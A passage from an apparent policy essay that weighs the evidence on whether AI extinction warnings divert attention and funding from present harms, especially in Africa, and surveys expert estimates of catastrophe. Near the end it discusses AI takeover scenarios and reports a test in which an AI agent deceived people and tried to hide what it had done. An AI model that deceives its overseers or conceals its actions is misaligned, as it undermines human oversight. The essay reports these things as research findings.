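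International incident databases are only a partial remedy, since they rely heavily on press reports. A mistranslated prescription in a rural clinic is unlikely to make the news, and the nurse may never learn that the software was at fault. Health ministries could start by asking clinics that use AI tools to record the tool, the language and the error whenever a mistake reaches a patient. These records would cost little and would reveal errors that laboratories in Maryland or California are unlikely to find.

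## Evidence on whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Better records in African clinics would show how much harm AI does there, but not why so few people are looking for it. Critics partly blame extinction warnings. If they are right, then without the warnings the public would worry more about present harms, governments would have stronger rules against them, or researchers would have more money to study them.

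The claim that extinction warnings crowd out attention to present harms is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened without the warnings, which nobody can observe. Suppose grants for work on biased systems rise from $10 million to $15 million after a famous warning. If they would have reached $20 million without it, the warning cost this work $5 million even though the total went up. If they would have stayed at $10 million, the warning may have helped. Researchers must therefore either create a comparison group or rely on trends.

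### What people think after reading a warning

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with different participants in each. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they differed only in content.

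Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
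| Size of impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many would look significant by chance alone. After the correction, only the 0.18 rise was clearly significant. The 0.42 fall in perceived impact narrowly missed the usual cut-off. That fall was the only result that fits the distraction argument, and it did not recur three weeks later in the largest experiment. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 and 0.25 on the five-point scale, but people still considered immediate harms more likely.

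This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or job losses. But ratings don't make people choose between concerns. Someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten and then spend her only free evening campaigning about one of them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and offered people a petition to sign, which might come closer to real choices, but they base the conclusion of their short article on the ratings.

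The experiments also leave out editors' choices. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about lending apps, and readers cannot worry about a story they never see. Some people who warn of extinction also claim that other dangers hardly count, which is different from a headline about one danger. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, reports that when Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

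Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. None of the participants in Hoes's study were recruited in Africa.

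### Extinction competes badly for attention

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Each person saw 15 sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a list of 18, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Overall, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

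Trippenbach and colleagues worry about catastrophe. They advise campaigners who share this worry to talk about jobs and children, hoping that public pressure will lead to laws that also reduce the larger risks.

If extinction warnings appeal to so few people, they are unlikely to take up much of the American public's concern. That weakens the second premise of the distraction argument, that the warnings take a large share of attention, at least as it applies to ordinary people. But messages about inequality also did poorly, and no theme covered data work or data extraction, so Americans who ignore extinction warnings are not necessarily thinking about labellers in Nairobi instead.

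Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. These results are awkward for both sides. The warnings do not seem to have made the public curious, but they also do not seem to have made people keener to regulate AI in general, which is what some of their defenders hope for.

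### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of extinction warnings exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms.

They accept that technology executives are prominent in policy debates. But executives were influential in many industries long before anyone warned about AI, and many academics and politicians also signed the extinction statement. Against the charge that companies steer discussion towards the future, they point out that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers also accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted to distract people with talk of future dangers would have had little reason to keep employees from raising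 those risks.

Their best evidence is legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as frontier risk. The veto is weaker evidence now, because California has since passed a law on catastrophic harm from frontier models. Still, the legislature acted on deepfakes one year and catastrophic harm the next, so it did not obviously trade one for the other.

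Even if the warnings did have such effects, Swoboda and colleagues doubt that present harms would have to be neglected, because stricter rules for present systems may also reduce the chance of catastrophe. They acknowledge that companies could distract people by talking only about future systems while playing down the harms of existing ones.

Critics have offered little evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms, and Swoboda and colleagues are right to demand it. But they mostly show that other explanations are available, which does not rule out some distraction. Almost all their examples come from the United States, where a governor with a large staff can sign a dozen bills in a month. A ministry with two people working on AI may have to choose between present harms and extinction risk.

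One source cited as evidence that present harms have kept their share of attention is a 2023 review by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the safety camp. He estimated how far searches for existential risk moved together with searches for other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, rose by 0.3. For most other topics, he could not distinguish the relationship from zero.

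These estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is doubtful because a new product or a lawsuit can prompt searches on several topics at once. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. Grunewald called his evidence weak, and his review came too soon after the extinction statement for slower changes in budgets and careers to show.

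### From safety to impact

Grunewald did find one sign of crowding out. At Bletchley, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Britain had said beforehand that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That argument is reasonable for a country that can regulate the companies it buys from, but it makes less sense for Malawi, which imports nearly all its AI and cannot fix a biased foreign model by itself.

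Since then, governments have given catastrophe less priority, which makes the summits a rough test of what happens when extinction takes up less of the agenda. In May 2024 the Seoul Declaration placed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) recounts that the American vice-president told the 2025 Paris summit he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to verify safety claims, notes that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and that the United States replaced its own with a body called CAISI. It adds that each change had a separate cause.

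If extinction warnings had been keeping present harms off the summit agenda, those harms should have returned as the warnings receded. At the Paris summit, they partly did. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the labour market and culture among the summit's five workstreams, and reports that its head had called for a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. But a year later, the New Delhi declaration left out bias and data work as well as loss of control. Some people who want governments to focus on advanced AI now feel crowded out, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) recommends giving the subject at least its own track.

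The third premise of the distraction argument is that attention taken from extinction would go to present harms. At the New Delhi summit it went mostly to commerce, which is a problem for the premise. The summit is a poor test, because the United States had changed its government and India had its own reasons for wanting investment. Still, the summits so far give little support to the hope that governments will protect data workers once they stop talking about extinction.

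Another result of the summits fits the critics' account better. In Seoul, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies promised to develop frameworks for keeping the risks of their most capable models tolerable. Silva reports that the published frameworks converge on biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold at which discrimination would oblige a company to act. NVIDIA's is an exception because it requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale". Cohere's also covers discriminatory results.

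Crowding out is plausible here because a framework that lists what can stop a release also influences what a company's staff spend their time testing. A model that mistranslates "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya would pass most of these frameworks. It is unclear, though, whether companies would have promised to act on bias if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. They may have found it easier to make promises about dangers that had not yet arrived. The exceptions show that one framework can cover both present harms and catastrophic risks.

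### Where the money goes

Philanthropists now give far more to prevent catastrophe than they did in 2023. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts grants from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), at $409 million in 2025 and projects about $1 billion for 2026, some of which may go to catastrophic risks other than AI. The bulletin's figures for all the funders it covers add up to roughly $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, though many are best guesses and some money is counted twice. Bao and co-authors' claim that existential risk attracts attention without matching resources therefore looks out of date.

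Funding for work on present harms has also grown. In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as a five-year, $500 million initiative. Its priorities include labour, democracy, education and the protection of artists' work, and its concern with security includes automated credit decisions. The $500 million averages about $100 million a year, roughly a tenth of what Manifund expects Coefficient Giving alone to spend in 2026.

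Gebru is one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings, so if funders had turned away from present harms, grants to DAIR, the institute she founded, should have shrunk. The Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records $1.1 million for two years, or $550,000 a year, approved in August 2023, soon after the extinction statement. The foundation's *General Support* records another $1.25 million for 21 months, or about $714,000 a year, approved in April 2025. Two further grants followed or overlapped with that one. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists $800,000, and the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 from Humanity AI.

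DAIR also received $1 million in July 2025 for a group of start-ups that provide services in African languages, according to the Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Huniki Federation initiative*. Of these grants, it is the one most clearly meant for African work, but it pays for building technology rather than documenting harm.

The fears that critics voiced in 2022 and 2023 have not come true for DAIR. But DAIR is famous, partly because of its quarrel with those who warn of extinction, and a less well-known group in Lusaka might have had a very different experience. DAIR might also have received more support without the warnings.

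The gap between the two kinds of funding is large but does not show that one has reduced the other. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who were funding effective altruist causes before the extinction letters and might otherwise have spent more on those causes. Coefficient Giving still pays for malaria nets, and in August 2026 it made its largest grant ever to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the charity.

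The foundation has also begun to fund work closer to the critics' concerns. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for research and policy work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. The budget is $10 million to $30 million, or 1% to 3% of the $1 billion. A critic could call that a token amount, but the foundation might not have offered the money if it had never become interested in AI.

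### What researchers work on

Researchers, like money, are in limited supply. Silva, writing from Brazil with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4%, and in 2025 it overtook ethics. Silva takes this as a sign that safety is becoming the dominant way to assess AI and is leaving out anti-Black racism.

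Ethics papers also increased, however, from 318 in 2020 (4.6% of all papers) to 1,213 in 2025 (6.0%). Silva describes a fall in their share to 4.2% at the seven mainstream conferences on machine learning and language. But the study's totals imply an average of 4.1% there over the six years, so any fall must have been from a peak between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share seems to have grown mainly at the expense of papers on neither subject.

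Little of the new safety work is directly about extinction. Nearly three-quarters of it concerns how models work inside, how people can attack them, and how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 papers were mainly about controlling dangerous systems, scheming, dangerous abilities or biological risk, while 58 were mainly about data work and 42 about the Global South. The count of 28 understates research on catastrophic risk, much of which appears outside conferences, for example on companies' own websites. But the papers on data work and the Global South each made up less than 2% of the more than 4,000 ethics papers. Ethics researchers were already neglecting the subjects that matter most to African critics, independently of any concern about extinction.

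Silva's method has limits. The models read only titles and abstracts, and when a second model disagreed with the first on sample papers, a human reader sided with the first model's label 73% of the time. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition of safety and found the two fields almost equal in size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. They also found that 83% of collaborations were within one field, yet about half of the researchers with two or more papers had work in both. Researchers can evidently move between the fields, so better pay or more jobs in safety could draw people away from ethics. Neither study followed individual careers to see whether this happens.

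### A test for African institutions

To test the claim in Africa, researchers would need to know how people there spend limited time and money. They could start by counting the hours that staff at data protection offices and ministries spent each month, from 2021 onwards, on complaints about lending apps, biometric schemes or surveillance. Hours are a better measure than shares of staff time, because the share spent on present harms can fall even when the hours don't. If ten people in an office all work on present harms and a grant pays for five more to work on frontier risk, that share falls from 100% to two-thirds.

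Researchers could test for crowding out by comparing Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, with the African countries that did not. Suppose offices in the signatory countries spent 1,000 hours a month on present harms before the summit and 1,100 afterwards, while similar offices elsewhere went from 1,000 to 1,300. Hours would have risen in both groups, but by 200 fewer in the signatory countries, and that difference would be evidence of crowding out. It would be weak evidence on its own, because only three countries signed and their governments were probably already more active on AI. Researchers would also have to check that hours were following similar trends in both groups before the November 2023 summit.

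An experiment with officials would give better evidence of causation. Researchers could randomly give each official a briefing on frontier risk, a briefing on present harms, both or neither, and then ask each one to divide 100 days of staff time among a list of real tasks. Because the total is fixed, giving more days to one task would leave fewer for the others. If answers typically varied by about 20 days, the study would need around 63 officials in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of ten days, and about 250 in each to detect a shift of five. Recruiting four groups of 63 might be feasible across a dozen or more countries, but 1,000 officials who handle AI would be very hard to find. Six months later, the researchers could compare the answers with the offices' work plans.

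Hoes and Gilardi's experiments would also be worth repeating with people in Lagos or Nairobi, in the languages they use at home and with rankings as the main outcome. The headlines should cover data work and digital identity, because people who have been refused a loan by an app may react differently from Americans who have only read about bias.

Funders hold the remaining evidence, because they know which African proposals on present harms they rejected and whether the money went instead to frontier risk, to another continent or to other causes such as mosquito nets. Coefficient Giving and the British and Canadian aid programmes could publish this information without naming the applicants.

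## What African governments and publics say about AI risk

Birhane's charge that longtermism is preoccupied with "first-world problems" raises the question of whether Africans share any of the worry about catastrophe. Government documents and opinion surveys can partly answer it. Few African governments say much about catastrophic risk, but they say nearly as little about some of the present harms that critics care about most, so their silence is hard to interpret.

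### Governments' strategies and speeches

Iluobe and Selvan studied 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also studied AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. There were too few documents for software to sort reliably, so they read each one in full and classified it by hand.

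They judged the strategies on four points. Tone could be enthusiastic, cautious or "instrumental", meaning that the strategy treated AI as a development tool that needs managing. Development emphasis measured how far a strategy presented AI as a way to transform the economy and public services. Safety covered how prominent risk and governance were, and whether the risks were proximate or structural. Framework depth measured how specific the plans for implementation, monitoring and enforcement were. They also sorted governments into three groups by their speeches. "Development Champions" say little about risk, "Governance Advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine strong ambitions with serious discussion of governance.

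Every strategy scored high on development. Nigeria's government links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's government wants the country to be the continent's AI hub. Scores on safety varied much more. The table gives the safety scores for the African Union and the nine countries whose strategies and speeches Iluobe and Selvan both rated.

| | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
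|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

The strategies of Benin, Egypt, Mauritania and Senegal also scored low, as did Uganda's speeches. Four governments' speeches scored lower than their strategies, and only South Africa's scored higher. One plausible reason is that officials write strategies for specialists and donors, while ministers give speeches to investors and voters.

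Where governments discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They said little about concentrated power, weakened democracy or the dangers of increasingly capable frontier systems. Morocco is the main exception. Iluobe and Selvan say its government has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African government has. But they quote none of its statements, so readers cannot tell whether Moroccan officials are worried about losing control of AI or about deepfakes.

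The study is small, with about three statements for each government. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language and translation problems, and these omissions may have affected French- and Arabic-speaking countries most. They do not list the documents or report whether two people coded them independently. They give the number of countries with strategies as twelve in the introduction but thirteen in the methods section, where they name them all. They chose statements in which AI was the main subject, and many of these were probably made on occasions that encourage optimism, such as the launch of a strategy.

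The distinction between proximate and structural risks is a more serious problem. Kenya's strategy lists data colonialism and "platform power" as challenges, and Iluobe and Selvan cite this as an example of attention to proximate risks. Yet their definition of structural risks includes concentrated power and technological dependence, which are much the same as the challenges Kenya lists. African governments may therefore pay more attention to structural risks than the study suggests. The narrower finding, that they say very little about highly capable systems as such, doesn't depend on how proximate and structural risks are divided.

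### "Existential risks" in the African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy recommends that the Union's Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". Iluobe and Selvan's conclusion that structural risks are "seemingly given no attention at all" in existing frameworks is therefore slightly too strong.

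The commitment is thin. The recommendation comes near the end of a document of more than 60 pages, which never explains what these risks are. The actions listed under it include training delegates, agreeing common positions before big meetings and creating a portal for major AI events. The drafters were mainly trying to get Africans to these meetings. They note that most take place in cities in developed countries, that travel is expensive, that African institutions often lack technical expertise, and that many African experts have moved abroad.

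The strategy's main list of risks omits loss of control. It covers energy use, water and electronic waste; bias and privacy; lost jobs, gender gaps, unequal access and intellectual property; and risks to African values, such as disinformation, foreign influence and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The section on safety and security describes a safe system mainly as one that keeps intruders out and does not leak data. Its three categories of threat (digital, political and physical) come from a British government paper on generative AI. Part of the Union's account of safety therefore comes from the North, but that part concerns fraud, synthetic media and infrastructure rather than extinction.

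Some of the proposals could still help with catastrophic risks. The strategy includes a plan for an independent ethics board that would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. The board would have no power over foreign companies. The strategy also includes fellowships and research chairs for Africans to study long-term risks as well as immediate ones. The drafters warn that military AI could wrongly predict a conflict, and that each side might then take a more threatening posture in response to the other.

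The strategy also cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain human control over AI and said that this should become a human rights principle. The Commission adopted it two years before the extinction letters. It may have been thinking of automated decisions and weapons rather than superintelligence, but its reasoning gives African governments grounds to oppose loss of control without accepting longtermism.

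The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge describes the African Union's AI policies as running "from industrialisation to existential threats". The policies do cover that range, but most of the continental strategy is about development.

### Leaders and advisers

African leaders often seem more worried about missing out on AI than about AI itself. In her foreword to the African Union strategy, Amani Abou-Zeid, then commissioner for infrastructure and energy, calls AI "a driving force for positive change" and lists its uses in farming, health and education. She mentions its ethical and security challenges only briefly. In 2026 Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said more bluntly, "Our slumber worries me more than AI", a remark that Iluobe and Selvan quote at the start of their essay. He seems to have meant that Ethiopians might fall behind, but he didn't dismiss worries about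 AI.

Specialists discuss catastrophe more readily. The Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), which announces an event on whether AI could override human control, quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that the risk is between 1% and 99%. The organisers argued that Africa must not be left out of the debate, whatever the number. Research ICT Africa reports that Darlington Akogo, at the webinar where he described his experiment with toxic substances, also warned that somebody could already be using such technology to design agents nobody is prepared for.

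Some experts combine the critics' worries with the remedies that safety researchers favour. Digital Watch Observatory's *Toward Collective Action* summarises a roundtable on AI in Africa whose panellists discussed digital neocolonialism, data extraction without local benefit, and disinformation aimed at female politicians. They also recommended AI safety institutes, safety benchmarks for government purchases, and non-AI alternatives for critical infrastructure. Such alternatives would be useful whichever risk one fears most, since a hospital that can still run on paper is better protected against both a dangerous malfunction and a foreign supplier that doubles its prices.

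### What surveys ask

Surveys are less informative about catastrophe, because the largest ones cover AI in general. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries. In Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, interviewers spoke to people face to face in early 2025. They described AI in one sentence, asked how much people had heard or read about it, and then asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel.

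| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard nothing about AI | 49% | 32% | 34% | 5% |
| More concerned than excited | 31% | 24% | 30% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 43% | 36% | 42% | 38% |
| More excited than concerned | 17% | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| Did not know or refused | 10% | 20% | 10% | 1% |

Americans were much more worried than people in the three African countries, but they are not typical of rich countries. In Kenya, 31% were mainly concerned, the same share as in Sweden and more than in Germany (29%) or South Korea (16%), while Brazil's 48% was close to the American figure. There is no clear split between North and South in general worry about AI. Some of the gap between the United States and the African countries also comes from people who gave no answer. Excluding them raises the share of Nigerians who were mainly concerned from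 24% to 30%, still far below the American figure.

Pew did not ask about extinction or any other particular danger, so a Kenyan who fears for her call-centre job and an American who fears superintelligence would have given the same answer. About half of the Kenyans had never heard of AI before the interviewer described it. The finding for South Africa looks reliable, because The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025) reports a similar result from a separate survey of over 3,000 people.

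The evidence doesn't clearly show that Africans would worry more about AI if they heard more about it. In many of the countries surveyed for Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (web edition), people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it.

The survey's findings on trust are awkward for critics who object to Northern control of AI. Among Nigerians, 79% had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, and the same share trusted China, but only 46% trusted Nigeria. Kenyans also trusted the United States (62%) and China (61%) more than their own country (54%). South Africans trusted their own country most (64%) and the United States less (50%). Poushter and colleagues point out that these answers partly reflect people's general views of each country. The answers suggest that many Nigerians doubt their own government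 could regulate AI effectively, though they don't show that Nigerians want to be left out of global rule-making. One person made a similar point in a recording for a town hall described in the United Nations' *Africa and Artificial Intelligence*, saying, "My biggest worry is our leaders in Africa".

The gap is smaller when people are asked how serious the dangers of AI are. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) gives the share of Generation Z in each of 33 countries that considered the dangers "very serious" in 2025. It was 39% in South Africa, 34% in Kenya, 28% in Nigeria and 25% in Egypt, compared with 40% in the United States, 30% in Britain and 24% in Germany. Age may explain part of the difference from Pew's results, but the wording probably matters too. Someone can think AI very dangerous and still be excited about it on balance, so Pew's results may not show the fears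 of hopeful people. In Morocco, where the government scored highest for caution, only 20% of young people thought the dangers very serious.

Some other surveys found much more optimism. *How Africans Are Embracing AI* reports on a survey by the website Africa.com in which 65% of respondents were more excited than concerned, over three times Pew's figure for any of its three African countries. Africa.com acknowledges that its respondents were not average people. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports on a survey by a Saudi foundation in which 92% of Nigerians and Ghanaians reportedly said that AI matters daily. That figure is unlikely to describe the whole population, since Pew had found a few months earlier that about a third of Nigerian adults had never heard of AI.

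GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria and South Africa. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, but that figure combines all 15 countries, so it doesn't show how many Nigerians or South Africans did.

Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys public opinion across Africa, has begun asking about digital life. Asunka and English report in *Connected and Concerned* that 52% of internet users in seven African countries were worried about the security of their personal information online. This supports the view that people care about data harms, but none of the findings they report is about AI.

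The Africa-focused news site TechCabal raised extinction directly in September 2026. For *Could AI threaten humanity?*, Adoyi (2026) asked eight Africans whether AI could become a threat to humanity, perhaps even "to the point of killing us all". Eight interviews are too few to show how common any opinion is, but the editors evidently expected African readers to be interested in the question.

### What silence can show

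African AI strategies also give little attention to present harms, so their lack of attention to catastrophe is not good evidence that governments think it is somebody else's problem. For *Africa's AI Policy Ambitions Ignore Energy, Climate and Labor Concerns* (2025), Obia, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, read 14 strategies, mostly from the same governments that Iluobe and Selvan studied. Only Kenya's directly mentions the exploitation of data labellers. It names Sama, but proposes little beyond better career progression. Ghana's and Rwanda's strategies encourage data labelling without mentioning how companies have treated the people who do it. Only three of the 14 mention AI's environmental harm.

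Silence about extinction doesn't show that Africans reject it as a concern. There is silence about the exploitation of data workers too, yet the court cases in Nairobi show that it concerns Africans.

Iluobe and Selvan suggest that governments favour near-term risks because these fit existing laws and have identifiable victims who can put pressure on politicians. Deepfakes can also harm politicians personally. This helps to explain why governments mention disinformation so often and loss of control so rarely, but not why they don't mention data workers, who are identifiable and have sued. Obia thinks that governments of countries with high unemployment are willing to overlook exploitation as long as investment arrives. A wish for investment could explain why governments say so little about either loss of control or data workers, because warnings about catastrophe and complaints about working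 conditions might each put off foreign companies.

Some governments may also have written their strategies too early to respond to extinction warnings, which first became prominent in 2023. Benin and Senegal published theirs that year, according to the African Union. Other governments may have had little contact with the debate. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the three African countries at the Bletchley summit, all have strategies that Iluobe and Selvan rated medium-high or high on safety, compared with three of the ten other countries. This is consistent with contact having an effect, but the three were probably already more interested in AI governance, and Rwanda published its policy in the same year as the summit. The ratings also mostly measure attention to near-term risks.

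Foreign donors do not seem to have put catastrophe on the agenda either. Obia reports that German, British, European or American agencies helped develop the strategies of Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia. Iluobe and Selvan rated two of these strategies low on safety and three medium-high, and did not include Lesotho's. They found little sustained discussion of structural risks in any of the strategies they read. Because donors helped develop them, these documents are also an imperfect record of what Africans want.

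Calling existential risk a Northern concern would also require knowing how often Northern governments discuss it. Iluobe and Selvan did not compare African strategies with European or Asian ones, and they accept that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first. The New Delhi declaration also left out loss of control. The people who talk most about extinction work mainly in rich countries, but that doesn't mean most people or governments there put it first.

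A low priority also does not show that the risk is low. A minister in Lusaka might believe that catastrophe is quite likely and still spend her budget on clinics, because she can do something about them. Her choice would be sensible given what Zambia can afford and control, but it would not be an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Similarly, the high level of concern in the United States is not evidence that Americans are right.

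## How likely catastrophe is, and which policies serve both aims

AI researchers and forecasters disagree enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is. They are still better placed to judge than anyone relying on opinion polls or ministers' budgets, which cannot show the likelihood. A government also has to ask how far its own money could change the odds, which gets much less discussion.

### A sentence from 2008

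On the odds of catastrophe, Jecker and colleagues cite a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, which calls AI "not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk". They fairly include the book's next point, that in the long term AI more capable than the human brain may be the main challenge to humanity's future. The claim that the risk was not imminent was surely true in 2008, but it was 16 years old when they published it, and it is very weak evidence about the risk in 2026.

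They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, to show that forecasters have no record of past AI catastrophes to work from. But Yudkowsky argued that without such a record, nobody can rule out a catastrophe or justify giving it a very small probability. The lack of statistics is a reason to distrust any confident estimate, high or low.

### The warnings of November 2026

Paul Christiano pioneered training AI models on people's ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A week later he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).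 Geoffrey Hinton told the Toronto audience that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

AI systems could take over without causing human extinction. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If the survivors permanently lost control of their future, that would probably meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, even if billions were still alive.

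Christiano points to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. These results show how capable the systems have become, but not what they would do with more freedom. He also cites more relevant evidence about behaviour, a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an AI agent treated people as an obstacle to its task, deceived them and tried to hide what it had done. The test doesn't show that the agent wanted power, but it weakens the argument that AI is harmless because it has no goals of its own, since an agent can do harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave it.

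Developers have not solved this problem. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, though he admits that few people share this view. A critic could point to his ties to OpenAI, which profits from AI, but this policy would cost the company money.

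### What other experts think

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. People usually quote the median, but a government that trusted every respondent equally would calculate expected losses from the mean, which reflects the very high answers.

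The survey question set no deadline, so someone who expected disaster in 2300 could have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2030. Christiano's 10% for a single year is therefore far more alarming than a survey answer of 10%. The survey is also three years old, and skilled AI developers may be poor forecasters. Kauk notes that experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, differ by roughly a factor of ten in their estimates.

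Kauk asked 241 AI models the same question. Their answers were much closer together than the researchers', with a median of 10%, but he thinks they probably reflected the models' training data, including published surveys. An official in Lilongwe who asks a chatbot may wrongly conclude that experts agree on 10%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters judged that AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050, though it could fall far short of extinction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Some researchers give high probabilities of catastrophe. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of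 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no stated deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

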